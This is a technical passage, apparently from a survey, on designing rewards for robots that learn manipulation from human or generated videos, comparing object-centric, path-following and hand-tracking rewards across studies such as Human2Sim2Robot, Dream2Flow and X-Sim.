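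Other people in the scene cause a similar problem. Erasing everyone from the video removes a passer-by, but not what they changed. If a passer-by slides the block to the mark, the robot gets the full reward even if it stands still.

A moving camera can make the whole scene seem to change. This is acceptable in *Focus on Impact* (2021), which rewards a robot exploring a building for the difference between one camera image and the next, because the goal is to see new places and nothing in the rooms has to move. In the block task, the same reward would reward the robot for shaking its camera. Parisi and colleagues cancel part of the effect by joining four views, taken at fixed compass directions, into a panorama that stays the same when the robot turns on the spot but still changes when it walks. Hu and colleagues assume a camera that stays still.

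Even when the camera is fixed, its position affects the result. Liang and colleagues found that switching the main camera changed a model's judgment of whether the robot was progressing more often than rerunning the same input did. When the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the models that compared pairs of images still reported progress. None of the 27 models had a way to report that the view was insufficient.

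## End state, full path and starting hand pose: how much of a demonstration to keep

A video of someone putting a plate in a dishrack shows where the plate ends up, how it gets there and what the hand does on the way. The rewards described so far use different amounts of this information. VIP uses a final image, while HuDOR uses the object's whole path and also replays the person's fingertip movements. In *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much is worth keeping. Their system, Human2Sim2Robot, trains a robot hand in simulation from one human video, and they replaced its parts one at a time to see what the robot could still learn.

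### From one video to a trained hand

The process has five steps:

1. Someone scans the table and the object with phone apps. This takes a few minutes and produces a copy of the scene for the simulator.
2. A depth camera films a person doing the task once, and a pose estimator finds the object's pose in every frame. These poses form the path that the robot's object should follow.
3. Software finds the first moment at which the object moves faster than 5 cm per second, steps back by up to a second, and estimates the pose of the person's hand there. Depth measurements correct this estimate, which can otherwise be 20–30 cm off.
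4. The software fits the robot to that hand pose. It lines up the base of the robot's middle finger with the person's knuckle, then moves the robot's fingertips to where the person's were.
5. The robot, a seven-joint arm with a four-fingered Allegro hand, practises in simulation from that starting pose. Thousands of copies practise at once for 5 to 24 hours, which adds up to roughly a year of experience. The finished policy then runs on the real arm without further training.

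The reward depends only on the object:

r = exp(−α d), where d = Σᵢ ‖T_goal kᵢ − T_obj kᵢ‖.

T_obj is the object's current pose, and T_goal is the pose the person's object had at the same point in the video. The anchor points kᵢ are usually three imaginary points fixed to the object, each a distance L from its origin along one of its axes. Lum and colleagues set L to 20 cm and α to 10.

If the block faces the right way but is 2 cm from its target position, each anchor is 2 cm off, so d is 6 cm and the reward is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. If the block is in the right place but rotated a quarter turn about one axis, the anchor on that axis is still correct and the other two are each off by √2·L, about 28 cm. That makes d about 57 cm and the reward almost zero.

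L therefore sets how large a rotation must be to lower the reward as much as a given shift. The 2 cm shift equals a turn of about 9° when L is 20 cm and about 17° when L is 10 cm. The surface points in *FlashDexRetarget* also combine position and rotation, but there the balance depends on the object's size, because the surface of a small object hardly moves when it turns. Anchor points can also make the reward ignore a rotation that doesn't matter. For a round plate, removing the two anchors off its axis of symmetry lets the plate spin without losing reward.

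An attempt ends early if d exceeds 25 cm, or if the robot's palm is more than 25 cm from the object.

### The plate that must first be tilted

In the most informative tests, a plate lies flat on the table next to a fixed box and is too large to grasp in that position. The person in the video tilts it up against the box, lifts it and puts it in the rack. Lum and colleagues trained the robot in simulation three times with each of four versions of T_goal.

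| Target pose at each moment | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| The final pose throughout | Pushed for the rack directly, could not pick the plate up and got stuck |
| A straight-line blend from the first pose to the last | Got stuck in the same way |
| The person's path, cut down to waypoints | Learned the task more slowly, with jerky movements |
| The person's full path | Learned fastest and reached the highest reward |

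A reward for the final pose gives the robot little for tilting the plate against the box, and the robot would have to spend a long time on low-reward movements before it could lift the plate. The straight-line blend has a similar problem because it requires the plate to rise off the table immediately. With waypoints, the robot jerks because the target jumps from one pose to the next.

The same trap can arise in the block task. Suppose a heavy bowl stands between the block and the mark, so the person first pushed the block 20 cm sideways to get around it. This push increases the block's distance from the mark from 30 cm to 36 cm. A reward of minus the distance to the mark therefore drops from −30 to −36, even though the move is necessary, whereas a reward for following the person's path stays at its maximum.

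The final pose still describes the task correctly, because a robot that got the plate into the rack would score higher than one that was stuck, as long as enough of the episode remained afterward. The robot failed because it never found the solution, so the intermediate poses serve largely as guidance, although Lum and colleagues say the whole path specifies the task. Those poses also restrict how the task can be done. A robot with a suction cup could lift the plate straight off the table, but it would lose reward for skipping the tilt. It would also score zero under the researchers' grading of the real task, which gives no credit if the tilt fails.

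End-state rewards are reasonable when the object can move steadily closer to its goal, as in pushing a block across a clear table or closing a drawer. If the object has to move away first, the robot needs information from the middle of the demonstration. A few waypoints may be enough, since the robot did learn from them. Dividing the task into stages, as GORDON does, is another way to provide this information. GraphIRL's learned embedding could in principle place a tilted plate closer to the end of the task than a flat one, even though the tilted plate is no closer in space.

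The evidence for the full path comes from one task, and Lum and colleagues report average reward instead of success rates. The 25 cm limit for ending attempts may also have contributed to the failures. A plate lying flat is far from its final pose in the rack, and the researchers don't say whether they relaxed the limit for that version.

### The flat reward before first contact

A reward computed only from the block doesn't depend on where the hand is until the hand touches the block. If the target moves, the reward falls as the target leaves the block behind, but it falls just as fast for a hand 1 cm from the block as for one 20 cm away. The reward therefore doesn't guide the hand toward the block, and a robot with 23 joints has to find a useful touch by chance.

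Oiu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Video2Sim2Real*, measured how often this happens. They trained a simulated arm and four-fingered hand on seven tasks, each from one human video, with a reward for moving the centre of the object's tracked points as the person had moved it. Some versions began from the person's hand pose just before contact, a method they took from Human2Sim2Robot. Some added rewards for approaching, touching and lifting the object. Four of the tasks required lifting, and the table shows how often the robot lifted the object in each.

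| Version | Apple | Peach | Seasoning | Toy | Full success, all seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Object reward and added terms | 43% | 20% | 7% | 0% | 15.7% |
| Starting pose, object reward | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 6.2% |
| Starting pose, object reward and added terms | 67% | 47% | 73% | 7% | 19.5% |

With the object reward alone, the robot never lifted anything. All of its successes came from pushing a book, where almost any touch from the right side moves it usefully. With the added terms, especially the starting pose, the robot got objects off the table much more often, but it still rarely finished a lifting task.

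Lum and colleagues found the starting pose far more useful. They trained the robot on the plate task from four starting poses, again three times each. Starting from a default rest pose, or from the person's hand pose moved 20 cm back, gave the worst results because the hand had too far to go. An open hand 5 cm above the plate did slightly better but never led to a successful policy. Only the person's pose, close to the plate, worked well. That pose also conveys part of the person's strategy. The failure from overhead suggests that closeness alone isn't enough, since a hand above a flat plate is in a poor position to tilt it.

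The two studies are hard to compare directly. Oiu and colleagues limited each training run to 10 hours, built their simulated objects automatically from camera images, and used a reward that tracks only the object's centre. They also tested the starting pose as a baseline for their own method, which corrects the hand's pose at a few key moments and succeeded 91% of the time. Their result is better read as a sign that the starting-pose method depends on its other parts than as a failed replication.

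A robot can also start from more than one moment of the demonstration. *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (2026) picks a random frame for each episode and places the hand and the object as they were in that frame, so the robot practises every phase of the task in parallel. This resembles the intermediate starts in Dex-One2Many. Starting from random frames requires a usable estimate of the hand's pose in every frame, even when the object hides the fingers, whereas Human2Sim2Robot needs only one clear view of the hand before contact.

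Other methods keep the hand in the reward. *HERMES* (2025) adds a term based on the vectors from the object's centre to each fingertip and palm, and uses the same reward design for different tasks. *Grounding Generated Video Plans in Simulation Towards Versatile Dexterous Controllers* (2026) adds one term for bringing the fingertips close to the object and another for touching it with several fingers.

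### Following the person's hand throughout

If one hand pose helps, the whole hand movement might help more. Lum and colleagues tried this on the plate by adding a second term to the reward,

r_hand = exp(−α ‖X − X_person‖),

where X holds the positions of the robot's fingertips and X_person the positions taken from the video. The robot learned the task, but more slowly, because it first improved its hand tracking in ways that did not always help with the plate. After full training it did no better than the robot that had only the starting pose.

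This term can give a robot that misplaces the block a higher reward than one that places it correctly. Suppose one robot copies the fingertips perfectly but leaves the block 3 cm out of place, so that d is 9 cm. It earns exp(−0.9) + 1, or about 1.41. Another robot puts the block exactly where it should be, but its grip leaves its fingertips a total of 15 cm from the person's. It earns 1 + exp(−1.5), or about 1.22.

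The plate task shows why a robot might need a different grip from the person demonstrating the task. The person lifted the plate's edge with the little and ring fingers before grasping it. The robot's Allegro hand is much larger than a human hand, and after training it tilted the plate with its ring finger, then gripped it between its index and middle fingers. The starting pose led the robot towards the person's strategy but still let it find this grip.

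Another version replayed the person's whole hand movement and let the robot learn only corrections to it. On the plate, this did much worse than starting from the single pose, because errors in the estimated hand movement gave the robot a poor motion to correct. Oiu and colleagues found the opposite order. Learning corrections succeeded 49.5% of the time in their tests, more than any other existing approach, but all of those successes came from the three pushing tasks and the seasoning task, where the replayed motion was already fairly good. How much of the hand's movement is worth keeping seems to depend largely on how accurately software can recover it.

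Some methods keep the hand's movement but give it less influence. In *Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking*, the object term has the highest weight and defines success, while the hand term guides the approach, grip and release. *EgoEngine* (2026) treats similarity to the person's hand as a soft preference and switches it off entirely for one dataset. Although *Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* gives the hand term less weight, it also ends an episode as soon as the wrist or fingers stray too far from the demonstration, which makes the hand's path close to compulsory during that part of training.

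Lum and colleagues tested seven tasks on the real arm, with ten attempts at each. The tasks included pushing a snack box, tipping it against a wall, holding a pitcher over a saucepan and racking the plate. The average score, with partial credit for multi-step tasks, was about 92%. This was 67 percentage points higher than replaying the person's movements, 55 points higher than a replay adjusted for the object's starting position, and 68 points higher than behaviour cloning, the plain form of imitation learning.

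As with HuDOR, these margins mostly measure how much practice helps. The researchers generated the behaviour-cloning policy's 30 demonstrations by shifting the object and replaying the same estimated hand movement, so its training data contained the replay's errors. Adjusted replay did well at tipping the box, which needs little precision. The simulated plate tests are more informative about which parts of the video to keep.

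Human2Sim2Robot failed mainly when a policy had exploited errors in the simulator, such as the wrong friction between the object and the table, or when the hand hid the object and the pose estimator lost it. The plate was the hardest object because it is thin and easily slipped out of the large hand. All the tests used one arm and one hand, and the reward tracked a single rigid object in each task.

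### When guidance leaves the task unchanged

The difference between specification and guidance has a precise version for rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add a term of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to any reward without changing which policies are best. Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one and γ is the discount factor. Φ is a potential, a number that the designer assigns to each state, such as minus the distance from the hand to the block. Adding F is called potential-based shaping.

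The reason is that the potentials cancel. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted terms add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does in between. Every policy's expected total changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

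Rewarding movement towards a goal without penalising movement away can teach an agent to go back and forth or in circles. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, describes a bicycle route on which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding 3 for every step towards the goal makes a step forward worth +2, while a step back is still worth −1. Each forward-and-back pair gains 1, so riding back and forth for ever yields more reward than reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step away makes the pair worth −2 and removes the incentive. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20–50 metres in radius.

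*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason to count potential-based terms as guidance. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of the future reward from each action. Wiewiora proved that adding F to the reward leads to the same updates as adding Φ to the initial estimates and leaving the reward unchanged. The potential is in effect a first guess that experience then corrects.

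Several approach terms in use are not potential-based. *Dex-X* (2026) gives the robot a reward of 1/(1 + 5d) at each step, where d is the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object. If distances are in metres, a fingertip 20 cm away earns 0.5 per step and a touching fingertip earns 1. A potential-based version would set Φ to this expression and reward only changes in Φ. The table compares the total reward from each version over ten steps for a hand that starts 20 cm from the block, with no discounting and Φ set to zero when the episode ends.

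| What the hand does | Reward for being near | Reward for change in nearness |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the block in one step and stays | 10 | −0.5 |
| Alternates between touching and 20 cm away | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Stays 20 cm away | 5 | −0.5 |

The total in the last column is the same in every row, but the rewards arrive at different times. The learner receives +0.5 as soon as the hand reaches the block and loses it only at the end, so there is still an early sign that approaching is worthwhile. Because the total never varies, a potential-based term also cannot specify a task by itself.

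Rewarding the robot for being near an object can change which policy is best, but often doesn't. Ng and colleagues showed that some added reward terms may make a poor policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. In manipulation, one can usually assume that the robot has to be near an object to move it. *Dex-X* also gives approaching a weight of only 2, compared with 8 for the object's position and 6 for its rotation. GenFlowRL rewards nearness during the approach, but caps that reward well below the one for completing the task, so hovering beside the object never earns more reward than finishing.

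*FlashDexRetarget* uses a milder term, which penalises a fingertip only for being farther from the object than the person's fingertip was at the same moment. This term is not a potential difference either, so it can change which policy is best, but only if the original best policy needs to keep the fingers farther away than the person did, such as by giving the block a quick push and letting it slide. A best policy that keeps the fingers at least as close as the person's stays best, because it incurs no penalty and the term never adds reward to other policies.

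The hand-tracking term that Lum and colleagues tested also fails the condition. A designer could fix this by using the term as a potential and rewarding the robot for moving its fingertips closer to the person's. The target would move as the video advanced, but Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.

Starting from the person's hand pose adds nothing to the reward, so it needs no such condition. It affects which solutions the robot tries first, but a learner that explored everything would still find the best policy from that pose. The 25 cm palm limit, however, acts as a hidden reward for keeping the hand near the object until the video's path ends, because the object reward is always positive and the robot loses all later reward when an attempt ends early.

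Incentives of this kind matter most when the robot has to let go. In one test by Oiu and colleagues, the robot started from an improved grasp and was also rewarded for approaching and touching the toy. It brought the toy to the right pose in 87% of attempts but never succeeded, because success also required releasing it. Letting go would have lost the contact reward without increasing the object reward, since the toy's position was the same whether or not the hand was touching it.

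## Using the reward on a robot body that was not in the videos

A reward computed from the block alone applies equally to a gripper, a suction cup and a five-fingered hand. Researchers often say that such a method "works on unseen embodiments", which can mean three things. Score transfer means that the reward correctly ranks attempts made with a new body. Training transfer means that a robot with a new body can learn the task by practising with the reward. Policy transfer means that a policy trained on one body works on another without further practice.

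Suppose the reward comes from the video of a person pushing the block, and the new body is an arm with a suction cup. Researchers can test score transfer using only recordings of the arm's good and bad attempts, by checking that the good ones score higher. To test training transfer, they have to let the arm practise and see whether it learns to push the block. To test policy transfer, they load the gripper's finished policy onto the suction arm. Leaving the arm out of φ(s) helps little with policy transfer, because a finished policy no longer uses the reward and still outputs commands for particular joints.

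A reward that scores a few recordings correctly may still fail in training. A robot in training reaches many states that no recording contains, and it returns to the ones that score well, even when those scores are wrong. The real-robot check of GenFlowRL covered only the scores of good attempts, whereas GraphIRL's test on a held-out body measured whether training transferred.

In *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024) show that a reward trained only on the order of frames in videos gave a high value to an image in which the arm had the right pose but had not picked up the cube. Their method, GCR, computes the reward from whole images and keeps correcting it during practice by training it to treat the last frames of recent failures as unlike the goal. Adding videos of other bodies made the robots learn faster. The researchers added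 108 videos of a Kuka arm to the data for a simulated Franka arm, and 100 videos of people opening a drawer to the data for a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The data also included videos of the target robot, which supplied all the goal images, so the experiments did not test the reward on an unseen body.

### Three bodies and one generated video

Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dream2Flow*, take the demonstration from a video generator instead of filming a person:

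1. A depth camera photographs the scene with no robot in view.
2. A video model receives the picture and an instruction, such as opening the toaster oven with one hand, and generates a clip of it happening.
3. Software estimates the depth of every frame, using the camera's measurements of the real scene to correct the scale.
4. Software finds the object in the clip and extracts its 3D object flow.

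The generated videos leave out the robot because video models without special training on robots tend to produce implausible contact between robots and objects. These models do much better with human hands.

To test training transfer, Dharmarajan and colleagues used a simulated door with a handle. A Franka arm, a Spot with a free-floating base and the right arm of a GR1 humanoid each learned a separate policy with the reward

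r = 0.25 · (1 − tanh(10d)) + 0.75 · t*/t_end.

The first term has the same form as GenFlowRL's reward for approaching the object, with d now the distance from the gripper or hand to the centre of the door's points. The number t* identifies the frame of the flow whose points are nearest to the door's current ones, and t_end is the last frame in which the door moves. When the door is 40% of the way through the video's motion, the second term is 0.30.

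Under the hand-written reward in the comparison, the robot gets partial credit for approaching the handle and for turning it, and the full 1 once the door is open. The table shows success rates over 100 random door positions. An attempt counted as a success if the robot turned the handle and opened the door by at least 17°.

| Reward | Franka | Spot | GR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 99% | 99% | 96% |
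| Object flow | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two rewards did about equally well, differing by only one or two attempts in a hundred. The robots learned to turn the handle even though the flow reward has no term for turning it.

Each robot learned its own way to open the door. The Spot moved its base to extend its reach, and the GR1 pulled with the space between its fingers and palm, which was steadier than using individual fingers. A reward for copying a person's hand would have needed a rule for what the moving base corresponds to. Because the reward doesn't specify how the robot should move, a single robot can also learn different ways to do the same task. In separate runs with GCR, the real Spot learned to grasp the drawer's handle, grip from the top, hook a finger through the handle from above, or grip from below. With a method that also trained on the demonstrated actions, it always learned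 to grasp the handle, as the demonstrators had.

The door results are good evidence that one object motion can train several bodies, but they provide little evidence about learning from people. The video model was instructed to show the door opening by itself, so the clip was a ghost display, with no hand to cover the door. While the robots practised, the software calculated the positions of the door's points from its angle instead of tracking them, which removed another source of error.

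The 60 real-robot trials used generated videos of a human hand, but they relied on a planner for one Franka arm and involved no reward learning. The planner assumes that the part in the gripper moves rigidly with it, and searches for arm movements that would carry the object along the flow. It gives priority to the grasp nearest to the thumb in the generated video, so the grip still depends on the hand. In ten trials of each task, the robot put bread in a bowl eight times and opened an oven eight times, but covered a bowl with a scarf only three times.

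Of the 60 trials, 20 failed. Dharmarajan and colleagues trace 12 of the failures to the generated video, four to extracting the flow and four to the robot's execution. In one video the bread turned into a stack of crackers. In another a second green bowl appeared, so the robot dropped the bread where there was no real bowl. Flow extraction failed when an object turned too far or left the camera's view. All four execution failures came from the scarf task, in which the robot gripped the wrong point or moved too little. For a Franka with objects that suit its gripper, the video therefore caused more failures than the robot's body. The robot opened the oven in eight of ten trials with Veo 3, four with Kling 2.1 and two with Wan2.1, partly because the oven door sometimes swung around the wrong axis in the Kling and Wan videos.

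### Whether progress along the flow enforces the path

The progress term in the door reward depends on which frame of the flow is nearest to the object, but not on how near it is. This doesn't matter for a door, because the hinge allows only one path. But a block can leave the path, and it still gets the same progress value as a block on the path with the same nearest frame.

In the version of the block task with a heavy bowl in the way, the person pushes the block 20 cm sideways, 30 cm forward past the bowl and 20 cm back to the mark, all at a steady speed. The robot lifts the block over the bowl and moves it straight towards the mark.

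| Where the block is | Nearest frame of the video | Progress term |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the bowl, halfway along the person's path | Middle | 0.375 |
| On the straight line, 14 cm from the start | First | 0 |
| On the straight line, 16 cm from the start | Last | 0.75 |
| On the mark | Last | 0.75 |
| 5 cm beyond the mark | Last | 0.75 |

Once the block passes the midpoint of the straight line, the nearest point on the person's path is its end, so the robot gets the full 0.75 while the block is still 14 cm from the mark. The robot could stop there without losing any reward. The reward therefore doesn't require the robot to follow the path or to bring the block to the mark, and the door test could not have revealed this.

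A demonstration that ends where it began causes another problem. If a person opens a drawer and shuts it again, a closed drawer matches the first and last frames equally well. Small measurement errors would then determine whether a robot that has done nothing scores 0 or 0.75.

A designer could subtract the distance to the nearest frame, or allow the match to move only forwards through the video. Dharmarajan and colleagues' planner does something similar in a simulated task with a T-shaped block. It finds the nearest frame, takes the points 20 frames later as its next target, and chooses the push that should bring the block closest to those points. The researchers preferred these intermediate targets because aiming only for the final position could leave the block in nearly the right place but badly rotated.

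### Practice in a rebuilt scene

Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-SIM*, use a reward that does enforce an order. They scan the room and the objects to build a realistic simulation, then recover the objects' poses from a human video and reduce them to a series of waypoints. A simulated Franka arm practises with a reward whose main terms are

r = (1 − tanh(k·d_hand)) + (1 − tanh(α·d_pos)) + (1 − tanh(β·d_rot)) + 2i,

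where d_hand is the distance from gripper to object, d_pos and d_rot are the object's errors in position and rotation relative to the current waypoint, and i is that waypoint's number. The constants k, α and β set how quickly each term falls. The next waypoint becomes the target only when the object is close enough to the current one.

The bonus of 2i rewards the robot for moving on to the next waypoint. While waypoint 3 is the target, the bonus is 6 and the position and rotation terms add at most 2, so the total of these terms cannot exceed 8. Once waypoint 4 becomes the target, the bonus alone is 8. In the task with the bowl, lifting the block straight to the mark would earn nothing for the later waypoints until the block had visited the earlier ones. The target also changes only after the object reaches the current waypoint, so a slow arm doesn't fall behind as it would with Human2Sim2Robot's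 reward.

The policy trained this way needs exact object poses, which a real camera does not supply. Dan and colleagues therefore distill it into a new policy that learns to produce the same actions from images alone. For training data, they run the original policy in simulation with varied lighting, camera positions and starting poses, and keep 500 successful recordings of each task. In a further step they call calibration, the real robot makes ten attempts, and the simulator replays the same movements to produce matching images. They then train the new policy to treat each real image and its simulated counterpart alike, even if the attempt failed.

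Dan and colleagues tested X-Sim with a real Franka arm on five tasks: moving a mustard bottle, putting corn in a basket, putting a shoe on a rack, pushing a letter into line with another, and fitting a mug's handle onto a holder. They gave partial credit for stages such as reaching and grasping the object. They compared X-Sim with two methods that copied the person's hand. Hand Mask blacked out the hand in the video and the arm in the robot's camera image, and trained a policy to imitate the hand's movements. Object-Aware IK replayed the hand's path relative to the object. X-Sim improved task progress by 30% on average over these methods, and calibration added another 8%.

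The baseline that replayed the hand's path worked well in the kitchen tasks, where the person's movements suited the arm, but failed in the tabletop tasks, where the arm could not follow them. This is what one would expect if the embodiment gap were the cause. The other baseline, Hand Mask, rarely got beyond approaching the object, even when the motion was feasible, because a masked hand and a masked arm still look different. As with HuDOR, some of X-Sim's advantage comes from practice, which neither baseline had.

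In the letter task, X-Sim reached 83.3% progress, compared with 43.3% for Human2Sim2Robot. This comparison mainly tests what the finished policy takes as input. Dan and colleagues attribute the gap to small tracking errors, which can put a policy that relies on object poses into situations it never met in training. On a harder version of the mustard task, X-Sim reached 90% success with one minute of human video, while imitation of ten minutes of robot demonstrations reached 70%.

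X-Sim's experiments show transfer from a person to only one robot arm, a Franka. The last step transfers the image policy from a simulated Franka to a real one. A different robot could reuse the waypoints and the scanned scene, but it would need its own training and new images, because the image policy learned from pictures of a Franka and outputs a Franka's movements. The method also needs rigid objects that someone has scanned.

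### Several hands

Human2Sim2Robot was tested on only one robot hand, so it leaves open whether the same reward would train others. Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, tried three: the PSYONIC Ability hand, the XHand1 and the Inspire hand. They first trained a network on recordings of people handling objects to predict how the hand and the object will move next. For each new scene, the network generates a whole motion, software converts the human hand's part of it into joint positions for the robot, and the robot practises with

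R = R_hand + R_object + R_contact + 15 · R_success.

R_object measures how closely the object's pose matches its predicted pose. The robot receives R_contact when its thumb and at least one other finger touch the object, and R_success when it finishes the task. In R_hand, the end-effector's position and rotation each have a weight of 1, while the finger joints have a weight of 0.1, so the fingers are freer than the arm to depart from the person's grip.

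The experiment tested training transfer, since the three hands shared the motion predictor, the reward terms and all the weights but were trained separately. Hong and Zhang report that the resulting skills ran successfully on the different hands. The reward still differed slightly between hands because R_hand compares each hand with a reference converted for its own joints. The conversion matches five fingertips, so a two-fingered gripper would need a different conversion. The evidence therefore covers variation among broadly human-like hands, which is a smaller change than replacing a hand with a gripper.

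Policy transfer is rarer, but *GOTT* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) achieves it for one part of a task, grasping the object. The object's path does not specify where or how a hand should make contact, so *GOTT* trains a separate policy for this step. The policy represents every hand with the same 21 points and 26 joint positions, and marks those that a particular hand lacks. After training on several hands, it could also grasp objects with hands it had not trained on. The policy is rewarded for approaching the object, touching it on opposing sides, lifting it and keeping it steady, but the reward has no term for the demonstrated path. An arm-specific controller then moves the object along that path.

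### When the new body cannot produce the motion

None of these results shows that a new body can do whatever the videos contain. Write 𝒯_b for the set of object paths that body b can produce, and R(τ) for the total reward of a path τ. Ignoring chance, the best that the body can achieve is

J_b = max R(τ), taken over the paths τ in 𝒯_b.

An object-centric reward R is the same for every robot body, but 𝒯_b, the set of paths that body b can produce, still depends on the body's reach, strength, speed and grip. If the demonstrated path is outside 𝒯_b, training moves the robot towards the path in 𝒯_b that scores highest, and the shape of the reward determines which one that is.

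Robots often fail to reproduce the object motion that a person demonstrated. Kallakuri (2026), in *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body*, recorded 42 demonstrations with a phone and tested in simulation whether eight robots could reproduce the objects' motion. To pass, a robot had to keep the object within 5 cm and 15° of the recorded path for at least 85% of the scored frames, without collisions. Of 157 combinations of robot and recording, 31.2% passed and 52.2% failed. Software rejected another 14.0% in advance, and the remaining 2.5% lacked the data to judge them. A Fanuc industrial arm passed 11 of 17, while a small myCobot arm with a reach of 30 cm passed 2 of 19.

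The robots did not all attempt the same recordings, so these rates cannot be used to rank them. The simulation fixed the object to the gripper and did not test whether the grip would hold, only reach and collisions, so real success rates could be lower. However, the robots followed planned movements, and a robot that practised might find a way around some of the obstacles.

The simplest kind of impossible task involves an object too wide to grip. The Franka's gripper in Kallakuri's study opens to 8 cm. Suppose a person picks up a closed cardboard box measuring 12 cm on every side, lifts it 10 cm, carries it 30 cm and sets it down on the mark. The box moves in ten steps of 5 cm. The Franka cannot grip the box from any side, but it can push it. The table compares three rewards, leaving out any term for approaching the box.

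| What happens to the box | Path reward: average of minus the distance to the person's box at each step | End-position reward: minus the final distance to the mark | Dream2Flow's progress term at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot lifts and carries it (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The robot pushes it, keeping level with the person's box | −8 cm | 0 | 0.75 |
| It stays where it is | −20 cm | −30 cm | 0 |

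The path reward is highest for a movement the robot cannot make. Pushing still scores better than doing nothing, so in principle a robot could learn to push from this reward. Stricter versions remove that possibility. Human2Sim2Robot, for example, ends the attempt when the distances between the robot's box and the person's box, summed over three anchor points, exceed 25 cm. If the robot's box stays on the table, this happens once the person's box is more than about 8.3 cm above it.

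The end-position reward gives pushing and lifting the same score. This is useful if the person only wanted the box on the mark and lifted it out of habit. But if they lifted it to avoid dragging the tablecloth along, a robot that pushes the box solves the wrong task and still earns the maximum reward. If the mark is on a shelf, pushing cannot get the box there. The robot's highest-scoring option might be to leave the box against the foot of the shelf, because the reward function still ranks the outcomes the robot can reach and has no value that means "impossible".

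A reward that specifies more of the object's path gives more help to robot bodies that can follow it, but it also excludes more bodies because they are unable to follow it.

### Looser paths and feasibility checks

Some robot bodies can follow the path but not at the person's speed, and looser timing is enough for them. X-Sim moves on to the next waypoint only when the object reaches the current one, and Dream2Flow's progress term does not depend on time, so neither requires the robot to keep up with the video. Looser timing does not help a gripper that opens only 8 cm fit around a box 12 cm wide.

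A designer can also let the object stray from the predicted path. In Hong and Zhang's reward, an object 10 cm from its predicted position reduces the reward by only about 0.1 per step, if distances are in metres, while finishing the task adds 15. The prediction can therefore guide the robot without forcing it to follow the path closely. For the box, the tolerance would have to be at least 10 cm along the way to allow the robot to push the box instead of carrying it. It would then need to shrink as the box nears the mark, or the reward would accept a box left 10 cm away. Someone still has to decide which part of the path matters. Several videos could help, because if some people push the box and others lift it, the lift is probably optional.

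*Human2Any* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the part of the motion near the target, roughly the last 15–20 cm, and records it as the movement of one object relative to another, such as a cup tilting towards a bowl. One model learns these movements from human videos, and another learns from simulation how a particular robot can grasp the object. A planner combines the two and fills in the rest of the route. The method uses no reward, but it addresses the same problem. A movement that makes sense for the cup may still push the robot's wrist into an obstacle or take the cup out of the robot's reach, and a different grasp or pouring direction may avoid this.

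Human2Any scores partly formed candidate grasps and movements for reach and collisions, and concentrates on the promising ones as it refines them. If the planner instead generated grasps and movements separately and discarded the combinations that fail, it would need 50 attempts on average when 2% of combinations are feasible. In simulated scenes unlike those in the training data, scoring candidates during refinement raised average success from 55% to 71%. On a real Franka, the method succeeded in 24 of 30 trials across three tasks. An RBY-1 humanoid succeeded in 60% of trials at pouring from a cup and 70% at using a roller. Because the two robots did different tasks, the results show that the approach works on both but not how much performance depends on the body. The method also assumes a firm grip on the object, so it would find no solution for the 12 cm box and would not consider pushing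 it.

A grasp can also be feasible at first but fail later because the arm reaches a joint limit partway along the path. GOTT checks for this by simulating the whole movement for each of ten candidate grasps before choosing one. Kallakuri's software chooses the grasp that lets the arm follow the largest part of the path. In a test on two arms, 33% of combinations passed with this method, compared with 13% when the software chose the grasp with the best grip.

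Other checks reject the task before the robot moves, or warn the person during the recording. Kallakuri's software compares the gripper's opening with the object's width, so it would reject the box for the Franka. Thirteen combinations that these checks would have rejected ran anyway, and all failed, although eight involved robots whose descriptions listed no way to close the hand. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a phone to a hand-held gripper, and the phone's screen turns red when the demonstrator nears the limits of the robot's reach or joint speed. This prevents some unusable recordings, but only for a robot chosen in advance, and it cannot help with existing videos.

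Checking a gripper's width or an arm's reach misses most of the failures in Kallakuri's study, because more than half were collisions, which depend on the whole movement. Kallakuri also trained a model to predict, from a robot's description and the geometry of the demonstration, whether a robot absent from its training data would pass. Its accuracy, averaged over robots and with passes and failures weighted equally, was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

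## What a reward on objects cannot tell apart

A robot that follows the demonstrated path may still do the job badly. Suppose it carries a cup to a saucer twice, along the same path and at the same speed, but grips with a force of 5 newtons the first time (about the weight of half a litre of water) and 40 newtons the second (about the weight of four litres). The harder grip might crack a thin cup, but a reward computed only from the cup's position gives both runs the same score.

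### Why the two runs tie

Call the runs A and B. The description φ leaves out the grip, so φ(sₜ) is the same in both runs at every step t. A function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so the rewards are equal at every step, and so are their totals:

Σ γᵗ r(φ(sₜᴬ)) = Σ γᵗ r(φ(sₜᴮ)).

This holds for any r, whether it is a one-line distance formula or a neural network trained on a million videos. It also holds for a reward computed from the whole history of φ, because the two histories are identical.

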